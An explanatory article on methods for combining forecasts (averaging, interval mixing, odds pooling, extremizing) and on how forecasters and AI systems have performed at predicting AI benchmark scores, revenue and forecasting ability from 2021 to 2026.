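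Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, tested the three methods on the spring 2022 class's own forecasts. They report the share of students that each combined forecast beat:

| Method | One question | Five questions together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 62.7% | 86.4% |
| Median | 61.0% | 68.4% |

The mean does better over five questions than over one because students who get lucky on one question usually don't stay lucky. An average is seldom the best forecast on a single question, but it is rarely terrible.

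The ranking of the three methods is much less certain. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a class of 59 students, so the mean beat only three more students than the trimmed mean did. With only five questions, one surprising outcome could reverse the ranking.

Larger tests show smaller differences between the mean and the median. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that makes ten separate forecasts for each question. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and the trimmed mean 0.1142, against 0.1182 for a single forecast, so nearly all the benefit came from combining the forecasts, whichever method was used. In the tournament data of *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used the first thirty forecasts on each question, the median generally beat the mean. Wang and colleagues find no consensus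 in the older literature on which is better, so the class's big gap in favor of the mean was probably a quirk of those five questions.

The choice of forecasters can matter more than the method of averaging them. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of AI forecasters, leaving out the strongest model in each group. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so picking the best one makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

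In the Delphi method, people write down their own forecasts and reasons, then share them, revise, and average the final numbers. Writing the forecasts down before sharing them keeps the group from simply following whoever speaks first.

### Combining intervals

Averaging gets harder when people give ranges. Suppose one forecaster gives [2, 4] and another gives [6, 8], with each range covering one standard deviation either side of their best guess, or roughly a 70% interval. Averaging the endpoints gives [4, 6], which lies entirely between the two ranges. If their beliefs follow normal distributions, each forecaster assigns [4, 6] a probability of only 16%.

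Steinhardt and Jagadeesan instead mix the two distributions, as if flipping a coin to decide whom to believe. The variance of the mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the best guesses. Here the best guesses are 3 and 7, so the variance is 1 + 4 = 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. The combined interval is 5 ± 2.2, or about [2.8, 7.2].

The interval [2.8, 7.2] is much more sensible, but still a little too narrow. The mixture has two humps, and only 59% of its probability falls in that interval. To contain 68%, the usual share within one standard deviation, the interval would have to be about [2.5, 7.5].

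A third option is to treat the two forecasts as independent measurements of the same thing, which narrows the range to [4.3, 5.7]. Steinhardt warns in his slides that this risks overconfidence. In this example the forecasters' best guesses are four standard deviations apart, so at least one of them is probably wrong about how much they know.

### Four people who each say 60%

A reader of the blog post asked about a case in which four people each give an event 60%, each relying on independent evidence. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all give 60%, but the group should be more confident than any one member because it has four separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

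Odds make the calculation easy. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If everyone started from an even prior, each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.5. Combining all four people's evidence gives odds of 1.5⁴ = 5.06, or a probability of about 84%.

Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that this problem is general. When calibrated forecasters have different information, a method that always gives an answer strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts will practically never use all of their information.

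But the 84% depends on the prior. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the formula for two forecasts with odds o₁ and o₂ and a shared prior π: the combined odds are o₁o₂(1 − π)/π. Each further forecast multiplies the result by its own odds times (1 − π)/π. If the prior was 60%, the four people have learned nothing and the answer stays at 60%. If it was 80%, all four have found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 7%.

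Extremizing means moving an average of forecasts closer to 0 or 1. Forecasters usually move it away from 50%, but the last example shows why it is better to move it away from the base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

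The usual method has two steps. The first is to average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives confident forecasts more influence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers five runs of an AI forecaster, four of which give about 95% while the fifth fails. If the failed run counts as 50%, averaging probabilities gives 86%, while averaging log-odds gives 91%. Giving confident forecasts more influence helps only if their confidence is justified.

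The second step is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor d greater than 1. For the four people at 60%, d = 4 gives the full 84%. Real forecasters read much of the same news, so the right factor is usually smaller. Baron, Mellers and colleagues add in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that random errors also pull an average towards 50%, because someone whose true belief is 98%, for example, can err much further down than up.

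The objection is that people choose d by looking at past results. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging probabilities had a Brier score of 0.122 and averaging odds 0.116. Extremizing the odds average with d = 2.5 improved the Brier score only to 0.115 and made the logarithmic score worse. A smaller factor of about 1.5, picked afterwards, did better. But unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve them in hindsight. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited the earlier questions could make forecasts on later ones too extreme. When one critic tuned d on the previous 100 questions and applied it to new ones, it scored almost the same over the latest 200 or so as the plain odds average and the median.

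One way around this is to fix the factor in advance. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor that gives the best worst-case guarantee when each extra forecaster adds less new information than the last. It is about 1.5 for four people, which would turn a 60% forecast into 65%, and approaches √3, or 1.73, for large groups. Their proof concerns estimates of a quantity, so it doesn't directly justify applying the factor to log-odds.

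Extremizing has worked at least once, though. Alur and colleagues used a factor of √3 to avoid overfitting, and the Brier score of their system's average forecast improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions improved the score only to 0.1104. Extremizing may suit AI systems unusually well, since Alur and colleagues find that theirs hedges too much. In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for human superforecasters.

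Extremizing makes little sense for Steinhardt's four bestseller classes, which share the same fifteen books. Tammet and colleagues simulated the effect of using the wrong rule. When two forecasts rested on independent evidence, averaging them was the wrong rule but still achieved 79% of the possible gain over always answering 50%, measured by the logarithmic score. When the forecasts applied to alternative readings of an ambiguous question, averaging was right, and multiplying the odds did worse than always answering 50%.

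## Forecasting AI benchmark scores: MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, a few months before Steinhardt posted his lecture notes, his research group set up a contest to forecast AI progress. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, and 60 to 70 forecasters took part. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

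MATH consists of high school competition problems with free-form answers. The best system had scored 6.9% on it, while computer science undergraduates got between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and experts answering in their own subjects would get about 90%. The other two benchmarks test recognition of videos and of images altered to fool the system (adversarial CIFAR-10).

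| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the four questions were independent, the chance of two or more such misses would be only about 5%. Steinhardt found it worrying that the only benchmark to fall short of the forecast was the one closest to safety, though a single shortfall of four points is weak evidence of a pattern.

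Steinhardt had expected less progress than the forecasters did. When he saw their median forecast of 52% for MATH in 2025, he wrote that his own range might not have reached 50%. He suspects that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, though hardly any had recorded their expectations. He recalls someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

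### Why the forecasters missed

The size of the MATH miss depended on a single day. Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecasters would have been about 6 points too high. Their forecast for June 2023 would still have been far too low, at 21%.

Weak incentives may have played a part. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his interval only because of this limit. On MATH, though, he hadn't used all the width available, and he thought the 50.3% result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

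A separate forecast weakens both explanations. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, using software that accepted any distribution. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years of progress.

The more basic problem was that forecasters had almost no data to extrapolate from. In mid-2021, the only MATH scores came from two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were largely right. Google trained Minerva on extra mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. That last step added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added only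 7.

A reference class would have helped forecasters more than a trend line. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested checking how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly the jump later seen on MATH. The reader picked that example in hindsight, and plenty of benchmarks improved more slowly. Still, one such case makes it unwise to treat a score above 20% as nearly impossible, as the Hypermind forecasters did.

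### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. His research group spent an hour on them, listing considerations, looking up figures, making initial forecasts, discussing them and then revising them, much as in the Delphi method.

MATH scores had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in just under sixteen months. Steinhardt calculated this as 2.9 points a month, which would give 85% by June 2023 if the pace continued (the exact dates give 83%). Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their previous pace, which gives 71%. This guess affected the forecast more than the choice of curve, since an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the same two scores, would have given 88%.

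Next, the group listed ways to improve on Minerva. The most promising was a better method of choosing among its attempts. A smaller version of Minerva solved at least 68% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, but its most common answer was right about 25 percentage points less often. Steinhardt's median for the total gain from all sources was 21 points, which again gives 71%.

For that figure, Steinhardt assumed that some large organization would try. He used base rates to estimate the chance that none would. Six language models had set broad new records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the chance of a year with no major paper on mathematics at 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but the same slowdown could cause both, and a new language model might not be tested on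 MATH. He settled on a 12% chance of no major progress.

Steinhardt's combined median was 71%. The Metaculus crowd's median was 74%, so he raised his to 73%, with a 10% chance each of a score below 55% and one above 90%.

For MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82%. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model with the strengths of both would score about 74%. He added a year of progress at 75% of the recent rate to get 85%, then adjusted downward for the chance that no better model would appear. This partly counts the same progress twice, because nobody had built the combined model and building it would have been part of the year's progress. Starting from the actual record would have given 78%.

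### Right numbers, partly for the wrong reasons

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 82% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Moving towards the crowd made his MATH forecast slightly worse. On MMLU, the double counting helped him, because progress was faster than even the undiscounted trend. He judged that Metaculus did slightly better than him overall.

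Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. They had an extra month to forecast, and Steinhardt had already publicly pointed out that their median was lower than the score of a combined Chinchilla and Minerva. One participant suspected that, by displaying the current record, Hypermind had drawn less informed forecasters' predictions towards it.

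Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check it. OpenAI researchers set the new MATH record by training GPT-4 further, and he estimated how much each change had contributed:

| Source of improvement | Expected gain, in points | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among attempts | 8, possibly 25 | none that counted |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
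| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better-trained underlying model | about 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not on the list | 2 |

Steinhardt mainly criticized himself for considering larger models without considering that companies usually train them on more data too. He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, OpenAI used much less mathematical text for its extra training than Google had used for Minerva. He had expected better reasoning to come from better prompts, but he attributes the gain to training the model on its own correct solutions.

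The OpenAI researchers made the improvement Steinhardt had considered most promising by training a second model to check solutions and pick the best. This added about 10 points, but it didn't count because they used data that the rules didn't allow. With those points the result would have been about 80%, still below his 80th percentile of 84%. Six weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3%, and readers disagreed over whether that should count. Forecasting a benchmark score partly involves forecasting how someone will apply the rules, and in this case Steinhardt also judged the unclear cases.

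Two questions are too few, though, to show that he was well calibrated.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. They forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024, so in 2023 Steinhardt could compare their answers only with newer Metaculus forecasts. On that basis, he ranked Metaculus and himself above the AI experts, followed by the superforecasters and then Hypermind.

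The tournament's organizers could later use actual results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from 2025, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

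Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. But across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which proved correct for AI.

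### Does everyone underestimate AI?

The record on MATH had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, when Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed. Hypermind's original forecast for June 2025 was 52%. The Metaculus median from July 2022 was 88% for the same date, which was still too low.

Forecasts for other tests in 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted scores for the end of that year:

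| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They still underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

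Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, scored another set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most members of the same forecasting panel predicted. The score reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

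The evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2021 is strong for language, mathematics and revenue, but it doesn't extend to every AI forecast. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, cites an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions from before July 2021 that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated progress. In a 2016 survey described by Planned Obsolescence, researchers were too optimistic about robotics and game playing and too pessimistic about language. The recent underestimates also aren't independent, because a single acceleration in 2024 raised scores on many benchmarks at once.

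Forecasts can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace they and their coauthors had described, and later raised the figure to 75%. But Todd notes that even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

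In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple extrapolation algorithms, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits both algorithms. For MATH, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

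Past results support extrapolating trends to forecast AI benchmark scores, but the choice of trend matters a great deal. Epoch AI suggests that many people underestimated Cybench scores because they judged by how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Revenue was harder to forecast by extrapolation. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times. Tripling even an up-to-date starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

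Todd had considered two trends, a slower one from before 2024 and a faster one since, and often forecast something halfway between them. Progress continued at the faster rate. For the compute record, by contrast, the longest history gave the best forecast. Todd had also underestimated how quickly scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same rate of progress takes a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%, in a period of the same length. This holds only while scores are low, since a score of 60% cannot double.

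A straight-line extrapolation of MATH scores would also have been about 15 points too high in 2023. Steinhardt's discounted trend was within 2 points of the result, but he had to guess the discount. He discounted the MMLU trend less, but any discount there was a mistake.

### Can machines learn to forecast?

When Steinhardt reviewed the first contest results in 2022, his group had just released Autocast, a benchmark for training AI systems to forecast events. The systems were much worse at this than people. He pointed out that the same had been true of MATH a year earlier, and asked whether AI systems could improve at forecasting as fast as they had at mathematics.

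AI systems took about four years to match the best human forecasters on one major test, ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from databases, such as economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which tend to need more judgment about one-off events.

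"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", and the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. This criticism is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. But by May AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the database questions, which come with no market prices, and copying can't easily explain that result.

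Metaculus runs its own contest with current human forecasts. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Combining all 274 AI systems put them 12 points behind the professionals, so adding more forecasters didn't make up for including weak ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. It is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

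The best forecasting systems use much the same techniques that Steinhardt teaches. In a survey of people who built systems for a fall 2025 Metaculus tournament, 86% of the prizewinners said they combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Among the top fifteen, 40% reported calculating base rates carefully, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

Extrapolation also predicted the timing fairly well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute linearly extrapolated ForecastBench scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The July announcement came four months before the central estimate.
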